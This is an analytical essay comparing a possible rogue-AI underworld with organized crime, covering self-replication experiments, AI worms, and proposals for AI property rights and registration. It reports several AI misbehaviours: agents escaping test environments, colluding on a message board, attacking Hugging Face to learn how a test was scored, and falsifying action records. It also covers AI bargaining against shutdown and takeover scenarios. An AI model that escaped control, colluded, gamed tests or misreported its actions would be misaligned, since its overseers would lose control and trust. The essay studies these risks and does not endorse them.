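One agent reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Some models cost about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week, which would leave $32 for everything else. These figures suggest that simple work could come close to paying for itself, though they come from different systems and don't prove that any agent made a profit. In a 2025 test of harder work, including freelance animation and architectural design, a leading agent completed only 2.5 percent of projects to a professional standard. Models have improved quickly since then.

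In April 2026, Qu and colleagues judged that all the parts needed for self-sovereign agents existed and called such agents a near-term possibility. They also acknowledged that agents still accumulated errors over long tasks and often made themselves worse when they changed their own methods. The parts may fail when combined, even if each works on its own. An agent that gets each step of a ten-step plan right 90 percent of the time will complete the whole plan only about 35 percent of the time.

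### What agents had done by late 2026

AI agents got much better at replicating themselves within a year. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports tests in which agents had to do all the hacking and copying themselves. The success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent for Anthropic's best models and from 0 to 33 percent for OpenAI's. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a test of an AI worm, a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer, in an isolated virtual network. The worm spread between different kinds of machines using a model small enough to run on a single graphics chip.

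Rogue AI systems may be able to persist even on cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe Anthropic's experiments with devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. A small model ran on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of that class could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. Larger models, starting with GLM-5.2, could complete the process. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the usual rate.

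These results probably overstate what the models could do against real defenses. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps. Anthropic had not yet found a fully uncontrolled replicator, according to *Anthropic警告：小型AI模型数月内或实现自我复制，能推理、难关停* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

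The largest known incident took place at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate set up a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

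These agents showed several features of a criminal group. They divided up work, and some persuaded others to ruin their own chances on the test for the good of the group. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified records of an agent's actions. But the agents were still running on OpenAI's account, and their activity fell sharply as their runs ended. The investigation didn't cover a later break-in at OpenAI, so it can't rule out that a model copied itself elsewhere. In October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still listed full escape as hypothetical, but counted breaking in and breaking out as having already happened.

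Live Science describes a smaller case from a December 2025 study by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, in which an experimental agent left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and found no single root cause. Its checks before release had not indicated such serious misbehavior. The company also found biased reasoning, which had become less common in later models.

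80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a discussion of a 2026 study by the AI evaluator METR, offers one reason why an agent might seize computing power. Developers reward models in training for solving problems by whatever means they can find, or for convincing people that they have. An agent could therefore go rogue while pursuing an ordinary task, without aiming to survive. Such an agent might have no reason to continue after finishing the task, so it would be unlikely to establish an underworld. A human criminal could provide that reason by releasing an agent with instructions to spread. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats this as a separate threat and warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to do it.

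### Customers and other sources of income

Qu and colleagues liken self-sovereign agents to early malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains, but not to mafias or cartels, so most of the parallels with organized crime are inferences from how human groups survive.

They expect some agents to drift into crime. An agent that tries to earn as much as possible may discover that fraud pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. They also imagine an agent that sells drugs and hires people to deliver them. If the police shut it down, its customers would still want drugs, just as they do when a human dealer is arrested.

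That argument doesn't show that the next seller would also be a rogue AI. A human trafficker with an obedient AI system could do the same work, and could also open a bank account or meet a supplier. The rogue AI's main commercial advantage might be that it could charge less, because it only needs to cover the cost of running and copying itself.

A rogue AI may not need customers, because it could earn money by mining cryptocurrency or take it from victims through fraud. Legalizing drugs would deprive a cartel of income but would not affect either of these sources, so a rogue AI's income seems at least as hard to cut off as a cartel's. Spending the money is harder for an AI than for a trafficker, because many banks and computing companies check their customers' identities. Qu and colleagues point out that some computing services already accept cryptocurrency, so these checks would slow the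 growth of rogue AI systems more than prevent it.

### Copies instead of recruits

Rogue AI systems' clearest advantage over a cartel is that they can copy themselves. Mexico's cartels recruit roughly 11 percent of their membership in a year. Zhou and Freeman think a population of AI copies on household devices might double within days. If it doubled every five days, it would grow by about 15 percent a day, and each copy would start with all the skills of the original.

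In Qu and colleagues' model, the population lasts if new copies start faster than authorities remove old ones. The simple equation for a criminal group has the same condition, and limited enforcement capacity creates the same kind of threshold. If defenders can remove at most 1,000 copies a day and the population would otherwise double every five days, they lose control once there are more than about 6,700 copies. A single copy could multiply to that number in about nine weeks if nobody noticed it. Growth would eventually slow as the population ran out of vulnerable devices.

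Removing rogue AI systems can also be much faster than dismantling a cartel. Police arrest cartel members one at a time, but a software company can send the same security update to millions of devices. Unlike human recruits, copies of one model that spread in the same way share the same weaknesses, so a single update might stop most of them. This is probably the defenders' greatest advantage, but it is smaller against agents that change their methods. Makers of cheap devices also often don't send updates.

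Ordinary malware has survived under these conditions, contained but not eliminated. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later, although it had no ability to develop new ways to spread. Sourbut writes that cyberattacks cost the world trillions of dollars a year but remain largely manageable because defenders keep finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

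### Leaders and informers

When a cartel loses its boss, his lieutenants may fight over who replaces him, as they did in Sinaloa. If an AI coordinator were deleted, a copy with the same memory could take over without a dispute over rank. The worm experiment gives this inference some support. Single agents often failed to break into a machine, but the worm kept spreading because it had no single point of failure and other copies could keep trying.

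The attack on Hugging Face is more ambiguous. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and another became an important coordinator after breaking into Hugging Face's servers. By the morning of July 12, the runs of all the main coordinators had ended, and the attack soon slowed. But many other agents' runs had ended too, and the attack had not produced what the agents were looking for, so losing the coordinators may not have been decisive.

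Some groups of agents may also have a human boss. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer agents that share a wallet with them or pay them part of the surplus. A shared wallet lets the developer cut off the agents' money, and police who arrest the developer might be able to do the same. This would not work against agents with independent wallets.

Omertà would work differently among copies of the same model, because copies in the same situation would tend to make the same decision. If 20 copies always made the same decision, and the chance of talking was 5 percent, there would be a 95 percent chance that all of them stayed silent and a 5 percent chance that all of them talked. For the 20 mafiosi in the earlier example, the chance of complete silence was 36 percent.

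However, copies of a model don't necessarily share aims. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model conflicting instructions for rewriting the same software, and the copies attacked each other with self-replicating malware. Rogue copies that had picked up different tasks could split into factions and attack each other, as cartel members do.

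Investigators who captured a working copy of a rogue AI could also run it thousands of times to see which questions or offers led it to reveal what it knew, which Giovanni Falcone could not do with Tommaso Buscetta. They might then predict how the copies still at large would behave. But the captured copy could reveal only what it had stored, and falsified records could mislead investigators.

### Computing power instead of territory

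Haiti's gangs keep territory because the police can't stay there. A rogue AI would depend on computers, most of which belong to people who could switch them off. But the owner of an infected TV box may never notice anything wrong, and other infected boxes may be in other countries. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that there is "no single off switch" once an agent spreads beyond its original computers.

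A powerful model is easier to find than a small one because it needs advanced chips. These come from a handful of companies and mostly sit in large data centers with known owners and big electricity bills. Coca farming has no comparable bottleneck. Governments could make chip suppliers and data centers check their customers, much as Japan made banks and landlords check for yakuza. Small models can avoid these controls by running on household devices, but they are less capable. Rogue AIs would therefore have to be less capable to stay hidden, at least until small models became good enough for whatever they were trying to do.

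Running costs also make it harder for rogue AI to persist. The Mafia boss Bernardo Provenzano could hide for decades on very little money, while an agent on rented servers has to keep earning enough to pay for them. But an agent could avoid rent by running on hijacked devices, and a stored copy of its weights costs almost nothing to keep, so someone could start it again years later. If the weights are public, as they are for many models, authorities could not eliminate the model even by deleting every running copy.

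Qu and colleagues argue that control by governments and computing companies "affects prevalence, not existence". They offer this as a reason for concern, but containment is meant to limit prevalence. On present evidence, a scattered population of weak agents on neglected devices looks more likely to last than a large population of powerful ones. This would change if small models became much more capable, or if powerful agents gained lasting access to data centers.

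### Whether criminology applies to machines

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, asks whether theories of human crime can explain crimes by AI agents. He is a criminologist who coauthored the 2023 model of cartel recruitment in Mexico. He focuses on two theories of how people learn crime from each other. Differential association theory holds that people turn to crime when those close to them give them more reasons to break the law than to obey it. Social learning theory adds imitation and the effect of rewards and punishments.

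Campedelli thinks these theories are a useful start but may need major changes. AI agents may have no guilt or empathy to hold them back, and they could imitate each other far faster than people do. They could also come to view crime favorably by optimizing for a goal, without peers persuading them. He also distinguishes agents designed for crime from harmful behavior that emerges when agents designed with good intentions interact. Deciding who is responsible is much harder in the second case.

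The attack on Hugging Face, which happened after Campedelli's article, fits the theories about humans surprisingly well. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part, most of them soon after finding it. The speed fits Campedelli's expectation about imitation.

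Language models' resemblance to humans in behavior may not last. The models learn mainly from human writing, but developers increasingly train them on text that other models produced. Campedelli shows mathematically that repeated training of this kind can make a model behave less like humans. His result depends on how much human text remains in the training data, so it shows only that this shift is possible.

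Campedelli also doubts that existing police forces could cope, and suggests AI systems that watch other agents and step in when their behavior becomes too risky. Antivirus programs already do a simple version of this. He warns that such systems could be abused for surveillance. The agents' readiness to help their peers also suggests that an AI police force built from the same model might side with the agents it was supposed to stop.

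## Criminals' stake in society, and whether rogue AI would share it

Most criminal groups could do far more damage than they do. A gang that collects a weekly fee from a shop could empty the till and burn the building, and a cartel that bribes a police chief could usually kill him. Criminals hold back partly because they live off the economy around them. They also fear retaliation, have families, want to enjoy their money, and share some of the morals of the society they grew up in. Rogue AI systems might lack some or all of these reasons for restraint. Several writers have proposed laws that would give AI systems a stake in society.

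### The stationary bandit

In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson explained why people might prefer a bandit who stays to bandits who come and go. His example was the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang, who taxed people in his territory heavily but fought off roving bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because the next bandit would get whatever he left. A bandit who controls an area does better by taking a regular share, because people who expect to keep part of their harvest grow more.

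Suppose a village has a harvest of 100 in its barns. A bandit chooses a share t to take every year, and villagers who expect to lose that share grow only 100(1 − t) in later years. He gets 100t now and 100t(1 − t) in each later year. If β is again the value of next year's income compared with this year's, his total is largest at

t = 1/(2β)

as long as β is at least one half. Below that, he does best by taking everything.

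A secure bandit with a β of 0.9 takes 56 percent. He gets 56 now and about 25 a year afterwards, worth 278 to him in total, while taking everything from the village would bring in 100 once. He also gains by spending 4 on a ditch that adds 10 to the next harvest. But if a rival has an even chance of driving him out each year, his β falls to 0.45 and he takes everything. A bandit who expects the police to catch him soon has the same reason to take everything.

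Even the secure bandit in this example takes more than half, while Medellín's gangs typically charge a business about 3 percent of its profits. If villagers could easily move away or hide their crops, the bandit would take a smaller share, but probably not one that small. Medellín's gangs also have to worry that residents will call the police, so concern for the local economy can't be their only reason for restraint.

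The Knights Templar, a group in the western Mexican state of Michoacán, show what happens when this concern fails. They dominated the state's farming lowlands and handed out a code of conduct that required members to protect the poor. But they extorted so much money from lime and avocado growers, packers and truckers that farmers in several towns took up arms in February 2013. These militias drove the group out of much of the region within about a year, and federal forces joined them. Soldiers killed the group's founder in March 2014, and police caught its last major leader in 2015.

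Olson's theory predicts more restraint from a group with so few local rivals. Perhaps its leaders didn't expect to last, since the government was already hunting them. Local bosses may also have added their own charges, as several bandits in one village would. Haiti's gangs, which fought each other over the capital for years, fit the theory better. In Michoacán, other groups took over the extortion, and in October 2025 gunmen murdered Bernardo Bravo, a lime growers' leader who had spoken out against it.

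### Fear, family and morals

The best-known story of Mafia restraint concerns Thomas Dewey, a special prosecutor in New York whom the racketeer Dutch Schultz wanted to kill in 1935. According to Abe Reles, a hired killer who became a government witness in 1940, Lucky Luciano and other gang leaders refused because the murder would bring a crackdown on all of them. Schultz said he would do it anyway, and gunmen shot him that October. The story is partly hearsay, and Luciano's associates had another motive for killing Schultz, because they were taking over his rackets. If the story is true, restraint hurt Luciano, because Dewey convicted him the next year and he was sentenced to 30 to 50 years in prison.

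Fear of the United States also seems to explain an unusual apology in Matamoros, a Mexican city on the Texas border. In March 2023, gunmen from the Gulf Cartel attacked four visiting Americans and killed two of them. A Mexican bystander also died. Some American politicians called for military action against the cartels. Within days, a faction of the cartel left five bound men in the street with a letter that apologized for the attack and accused the men of breaking the cartel's rules about innocent people. Outsiders could not be sure that these men had chosen the attack themselves. Thousands of people are missing in the surrounding state, and cartels almost never apologize for them, so the faction probably apologized more out of fear of American soldiers than out of concern for its rules.

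The Sicilian Mafia's low profile after 1993 fits this explanation too. But fear restrains a group only if it can avoid punishment by behaving better. ALPHV, a ransomware group, told the hackers who worked with it not to attack hospitals, although some did. After the FBI seized its websites in December 2023, its administrators lifted the ban. Two months later, one of its hackers attacked Change Healthcare, which handles a large share of American medical payments. The company paid a $22 million ransom.

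Families give the state another hold over criminals. Pablo Escobar kept phoning his son during the manhunt, and police traced the calls to find Escobar. In 2006 the Rodríguez Orejuela brothers of the Cali cartel pleaded guilty in Miami and gave up their claims to a fortune, partly to protect relatives from prosecution and financial sanctions.

The evidence for shared morals is weaker. In 1989 the Sicilian Mafia murdered the mother, sister and aunt of Francesco Marino Mannoia, who had begun to collaborate with the authorities, even though mafiosi liked to say that they didn't harm women. Conscience does affect some individuals. Gaspare Spatuzza, who took part in the murder of a Palermo priest, said that a religious conversion led him to collaborate later. Of the four reasons, fear of retaliation has the clearest support in these cases.

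### Which reasons would apply to a rogue AI

A rogue AI would at first depend on the human economy for electricity, chips and repairs, and one running on rented servers would have to keep earning money to pay for them. This dependence gives it a reason not to wreck the power grid, but it wouldn't protect any particular victim. Olson's stationary bandit holds back because he can rob the same village next year and keep other bandits out. An AI that commits fraud online has no territory, and another fraudster can rob anyone it spares, so it is closer to a roving bandit.

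A rogue AI could also stop depending on the human economy. If robots and automated factories supplied everything it needed, it would lose nothing from that economy's collapse. An AI that expected this soon would already care less about human prosperity, much as a bandit cares less about a village's prosperity when he expects to leave.

Retaliation would worry an AI if deletion would stop it from reaching its goal, but losing one copy may not matter much to it if others survive. Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's question of what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to jail. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that an AI whose goals conflict with its owner's already expects the owner to shut it down or reprogram it, so the threat of further punishment adds little. ALPHV was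 in much the same position after the FBI seized its websites.

An AI has no children for the police to watch. It might care about its copies, but they can be replaced and need not be kept at a known location. It also might not want to retire. A rich trafficker may decide he has enough, but an AI trying to find as many prime numbers as possible could always use more computing power.

Morals might restrain some AI systems more than they restrain a cartel gunman, because language models learn from human writing and developers train them to avoid causing harm. Still, the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that the attack was unethical and joined it anyway. If a rogue AI lacks the usual reasons for restraint, the remaining option is to create new ones.

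### The argument for contract and property rights

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want to give advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. Their proposal is for systems of roughly human ability that plan ahead and have their own goals, whether or not they are conscious.

They start with a game between humans and AIs under current law, which treats an AI as its owner's property. The numbers are illustrative, and the AIs' payoff is listed first.

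| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If humans leave the AIs alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful.

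A law that only protected AIs from deletion might help. Suppose humans could still make AIs work, but had to treat them well enough that the AIs' payoff was 1,500 and the humans' was 3,500. The AIs would then rather obey than fight and get 1,000, and humans would rather use their labor than leave them alone and get 3,000. But this result is fragile. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AIs obedient, and would end up with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. The AIs would also have to believe that humans would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

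Trade benefits both sides, so each has a reason to keep its promises. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts could enforce a small contract like this one, though not a treaty against taking over the world. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack.

Even an endless series of trades may not be enough to keep the peace if each side discounts the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades are needed. If β is the value of the next trade compared with the present one, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − β), which exceeds 5,000 only if β is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, each side would have to value next year at more than about 80 percent of this year, and with one trade a week, more than about 97 percent. Larger or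 more frequent trades would make peace easier, but an AI that expected deletion within months would have little reason to wait for them.

Trade also doesn't remove the danger of mutual attack, because a side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking first. When peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only if the other side is at least 50 percent likely to trade too. When it is worth 14,000, that threshold falls to 10 percent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant AIs rights before they are dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

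They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that trade can discourage violence among people, but they are less relevant to a rogue AI that might one day have no use for people.

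### Barnett and Ball on a legal way to live

Matthew Barnett, who later cofounded the AI company Mechanize, makes a similar case with more emphasis on deception. An AI that humans can modify or shut down at any time has good reason to hide goals they dislike. If the law let it own property and trade, it could pursue many of those goals openly. Barnett's example is an AI of human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. With those rights, it would do better to buy or make paperclips than to steal them and risk deactivation.

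One critic answered that wherever the law draws the line, some AIs will want to cross it and will look for ways to do so secretly. An AI that can own property may still gain from starting a pandemic if it expects to get away with it. Barnett replied that lawmakers can choose a line that most AIs have little to gain from crossing, and that people are mostly honest because dishonesty usually fails. This reply is plausible for crimes that investigators can detect, but much less reassuring about a crime that a single AI could commit once with terrible results.

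Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in 2026 that self-sovereign agents are inevitable. Some people have told him they plan to release swarms of them. Ball expects some agents to turn to crime because it pays, but thinks a total ban would make this worse, much as the war on drugs worsened the harms of the drug trade. Under a ban, an agent couldn't legally earn its running costs, so it would have to earn them illegally.

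The comparison with drugs is only partly right. If governments banned self-sovereign agents, customers could still legally get the same work from AI systems with human owners, so much of the demand for the banned agents would disappear. But Ball is right about the agents' incentives. A ban that treats an honest agent like a thief gives it no reason to stay honest. Lessing found the same weakness in crackdowns that treat all cartels alike.

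Ball would instead give each agent a permanent identifier. Some identifiers would trace back to a responsible human, and others would mark agents that have none. Authorities could bar criminal agents from the legal economy and freeze their assets, while lawful agents could keep working. Agents without a responsible human might face limits on buying houses or controlling machinery.

One version of the plan would attach the identifier to the AI model, so that enough crimes by some copies could get every independent copy blacklisted. Ball thinks this would encourage AI systems that do research at AI companies to make their successors well behaved. But a law-abiding copy would lose its livelihood over crimes it couldn't prevent, and might then turn to crime itself. Giving each agent its own identifier would preserve the reward for good behavior, although an agent could try to escape its record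 by starting a new copy.

### Making agents hold capital

Cowen and Pearson propose giving "untethered" AI agents something to lose. An agent is untethered if nobody can trace its actions to a person or organization that courts could hold responsible. This can happen when its creator sets it free, dies or hides behind an empty company. Such an agent would have to register and hold a certain amount of capital, which it could lose for bad behavior.

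Suppose an agent can make $2,000 from a fraud and has a 30 percent chance of getting caught. If it would forfeit a $5,000 deposit when caught, its expected loss is $1,500, so the fraud is still profitable. A $10,000 deposit raises the expected loss to $3,000 and makes the fraud unprofitable. The deposit has to be larger when detection is less likely, and an agent that could cause billions of dollars in damage could hardly ever hold enough.

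Nobody can order an untethered agent to register, so the law would apply to the companies it deals with. Broughel's *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* explains that computing providers and payment firms would face liability for serving an unregistered agent. They would treat it like a stateless ship, which any port may turn away.

Agents with private hardware, stolen passwords or cryptocurrency could avoid these companies. Cowen and Pearson concede that the rule would mostly catch agents that were fairly law-abiding anyway. Broughel replies that bank identity checks have the same weakness and are still worth having if they improve behavior at the margin. He also suggests a small fee on each transaction, which would be trivial for ordinary users but expensive for an agent that makes millions of fraudulent attempts. These measures could make a rogue-AI underworld smaller and poorer, but they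 would do little about an agent that doesn't need the legal economy.

### When the bargain stops paying

A bargain lasts only while both sides gain from it. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs could still gain from trading with people even if AIs one day do every job better. For example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour would lose $500 of work by doing them. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even if the accountant takes an hour. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for more valuable work.

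This works only if people don't consume the resources the AI is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. If energy were scarce, Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI might do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope a very capable AI would relieve such shortages, for example by helping to build fusion reactors.

An AI that could win easily might have no use for a bargain. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave them more than that. But if the AI had a 95 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5 percent, it could expect about 90 percent from fighting, and humans could hope for at most 10 percent in a peaceful deal. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic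 Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar limit in its model, where peace is no longer an equilibrium once the AI gains at least as much from confrontation as from peace.

Rights might bring that day closer, because an AI with property could buy chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to those rights. AIs could improve their own abilities only under human oversight, could not invest in weapons or politics, and would have to disclose how they used computing power. They would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. Humans could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, so that even a winning AI would lose something it valued.

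Salib and Goldstein add that rights can't make conflict more likely in their model, because without rights both sides attack anyway. At worst, rights would delay a war and make it more destructive. This argument assumes that humans couldn't contain such AIs by force. If humans could contain them for decades, as many states have done with organized crime, granting them rights might be riskier than continuing to contain them.

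It could also be hard to take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein expect people would unite to do so after a serious AI attack. The history of organized crime gives some reason for doubt, because wealthy traffickers have often bribed the officials who were supposed to stop them. Laws against political spending did not stop the Cali cartel, and they might not stop AIs either.

Critics such as the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio worry that rights would prevent humans from switching off a dangerous AI. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that American law could still allow a reversible shutdown that saved the AI's weights and current state. They compare this to quarantine or detention before trial. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Corporations have rights too, but they don't pose this problem because a state can dissolve them. However, an AI with only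 a corporation's rights might doubt that those rights were secure, and so have less reason to cooperate.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, thinks that property rights could protect people even after their work had lost all value. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues that the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's property, which he values at about a trillion dollars, because each would fear being next. Weaker AIs might likewise oppose robbing humans, because better models would eventually make them obsolete too. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that property rights would also protect AIs, both from each other and from people.

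The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could rob those who produce nothing and leave everyone else's property alone. Assadi replied that AIs that are useful today would expect to join the unproductive group later. Filan suggested that they might avoid this through upgrades unavailable to humans, and Assadi asked why people couldn't have upgrades too, perhaps as digital copies of their minds. Assadi's argument is strongest if AIs can't tell who will be robbed next, but people have often been able to tell. In the early nineteenth century, British settlers in Tasmania took nearly all of the Aboriginal Tasmanians' land, while property rights among the settlers survived.

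## Whether a lasting rogue-AI underworld would be tolerable

Bargains would restrain only the rogue AIs that gain from them. Society would have to eliminate the others or put up with them, as most states put up with some organized crime. The argument for putting up with them has three premises:

1. Eliminating rogue AI would cost too much.
2. Containment keeps the harm below a ceiling.
3. Society can bear the harm that remains.

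The first premise follows Becker's rule that enforcement should stop where it costs more than it saves. The third premise holds for most human crime because societies recover from it. Medellín's homicide rate fell from close to 400 per 100,000 residents in 1991 to about 12 in 2024. Nothing could make up for the deaths, but the city survived and could try other policies.

Rogue AIs might do only ordinary damage in most years, such as fraud and theft of computing power, and society could recover from that too. But tolerating them would also mean accepting a tail risk, a small probability of an extremely large loss. If rogue AIs caused human extinction or took permanent control, nobody could try another policy afterwards. States usually enforce a ceiling on criminal power by reacting once criminals exceed it, as Italy did after 1992. This gives no protection against a first catastrophe that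 leaves no state to react.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

If the yearly risk of an irreversible catastrophe is p, the chance that it happens within n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The yearly risks in this table are illustrations, because nobody has measured the risk from rogue AI.

| Yearly risk | Chance of catastrophe within 50 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 4.9% |
| 1%, constant | 39.5% |
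| 1% in the first decade, halving each decade | 17.7% |
| 0.1% in the first decade, doubling each decade | 26.8% |

A constant yearly risk of 1 percent adds up to 87 percent over 200 years and keeps approaching certainty. If the risk halves every decade, the total never exceeds about 18 percent. The last case starts with a tenth of that yearly risk but becomes worse within 50 years. Whether an underworld is tolerable therefore depends heavily on whether the yearly risk falls.

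*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates two sources of danger. "State hazard" builds up every month that a dangerous model exists, and "step hazard" comes from each advance to a stronger model. Gan's model concerns AI companies' own systems, but the distinction also applies to rogue AIs. A pause in AI development would remove the step hazard, but the state hazard from rogue AIs already at large would continue until someone removed them or improved the defenses against them.

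In Gan's main scenario, a company that puts all its computing power into safety research can halve the hazard in 2.9 months. Bringing the strongest model within a limit of roughly 1 percent a month takes nearly six halvings, or about 17 months. But the scenario's numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is. The limit is also generous, since 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent in a year.

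Some philosophers expect humanity to pass through a "time of perils", in which the risk of extinction is high for a while and then becomes very low. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper, argues that this hypothesis lacks good support and shows that the value of prevention depends on it. Suppose each century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction. Removing all the risk from this century then adds, on average, only one century's worth of value, because later centuries remain just as dangerous. Similarly, a costly purge of rogue AIs would achieve little if new ones escaped a few years later, so the case for elimination is much stronger if it lasts.

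Elimination might also require giving up some of the wealth that AI could create. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models this trade-off with a number θ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses value to people. If θ is above 1, society should accept very little risk of extinction, however fast AI makes the economy grow, because even unlimited wealth would improve life only by a limited amount. If it made life 10 percent better, for example, it would not be worth a 10 percent chance of extinction. If θ is 1 or less, society should accept much more risk, and more still when growth is faster. The first premise of the argument for tolerance therefore depends partly on how much people value getting richer.

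### Two standards of enforcement

States already police some crimes much more strictly than others. They often tolerate drug dealing within limits, as police in a few of Rio's favelas did in 2001 when dealers kept their guns out of sight. But they aim to keep nonstate groups from ever getting weapons that can kill very large numbers of people. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires every state to pass and enforce laws that bar such groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

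Even the stricter standard allows many small failures. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency counted 4,626 cases of nuclear or other radioactive material outside regulatory control from 1993 through 2025. Of these, 359, or about 11 a year, probably involved trafficking or malicious use. Most of the lost or stolen items came from industry, medicine or laboratories and could not make a nuclear explosion. A bomb takes several kilograms of nuclear material, but most seizures of material that might be usable in a weapon involved only grams, and the last seizure of kilograms was in 1994. This record is encouraging, although nobody knows how many sales went undetected.

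This standard is feasible partly because weapons-grade material is hard to make and few places have it. Rogue AI is a mixed case because only the strongest models need large data centers. A government could contain the weak systems and try to eliminate any that could help kill millions of people. This plan could fail because a weak rogue AI, unlike a small amount of uranium, might make itself more dangerous by copying itself, improving its methods or stealing access to a stronger model.

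### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows why the stricter standard matters. It began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. One of its leaders put its wealth at about $1.5 billion, according to *Aum Shinrikyo* (Olson, 1999). It sold computers, ran restaurants and made illegal drugs, which it marketed through the yakuza. By the usual reasoning about criminals, a group with this much money and property had good reason to leave Japanese society intact.

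Aum Shinrikyo's founder, Shoko Asahara, taught that an apocalypse was coming and that only his followers would survive. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how the cult came to believe it should bring the apocalypse about, apparently after a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary elections. That year, members drove trucks around Tokyo and sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin. In 1993 they tried anthrax. These attacks are not known to have hurt anyone, probably because the cult never obtained suitable bacteria.

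Aum had more success with the nerve gas sarin. In June 1994 it released the gas in Matsumoto, near the home of three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute. On March 20, 1995, members punctured bags of sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* gives the toll as 8 dead and about 660 injured in Matsumoto, and 13 dead and 6,226 reported injured in Tokyo. The toll could have been much higher. Olson writes that Aum's engineers had designed a plant to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, but an accident had put it out of service.

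Aum had practical motives as well as apocalyptic ones. It knew the police were planning raids, and Olson believes it attacked the subway to kill as many officers as possible. Still, wealth did not restrain Aum as it does most criminal groups, because its members expected to outlive the society they lived off. A rogue AI that expected to get its own power plants and factories would be in a similar position.

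After Aum's subway attack, police arrested more than 200 key members. By 1999 the group was recruiting and selling computers again, and its successor groups have been under government surveillance since 2000. Japan ended the weapons program but tolerated what was left of the group. It could do so because the cult was much less dangerous without a laboratory, and inspectors can look for laboratories. It would be harder to check what a hidden AI can do.

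### Prevention, coexistence and resilience

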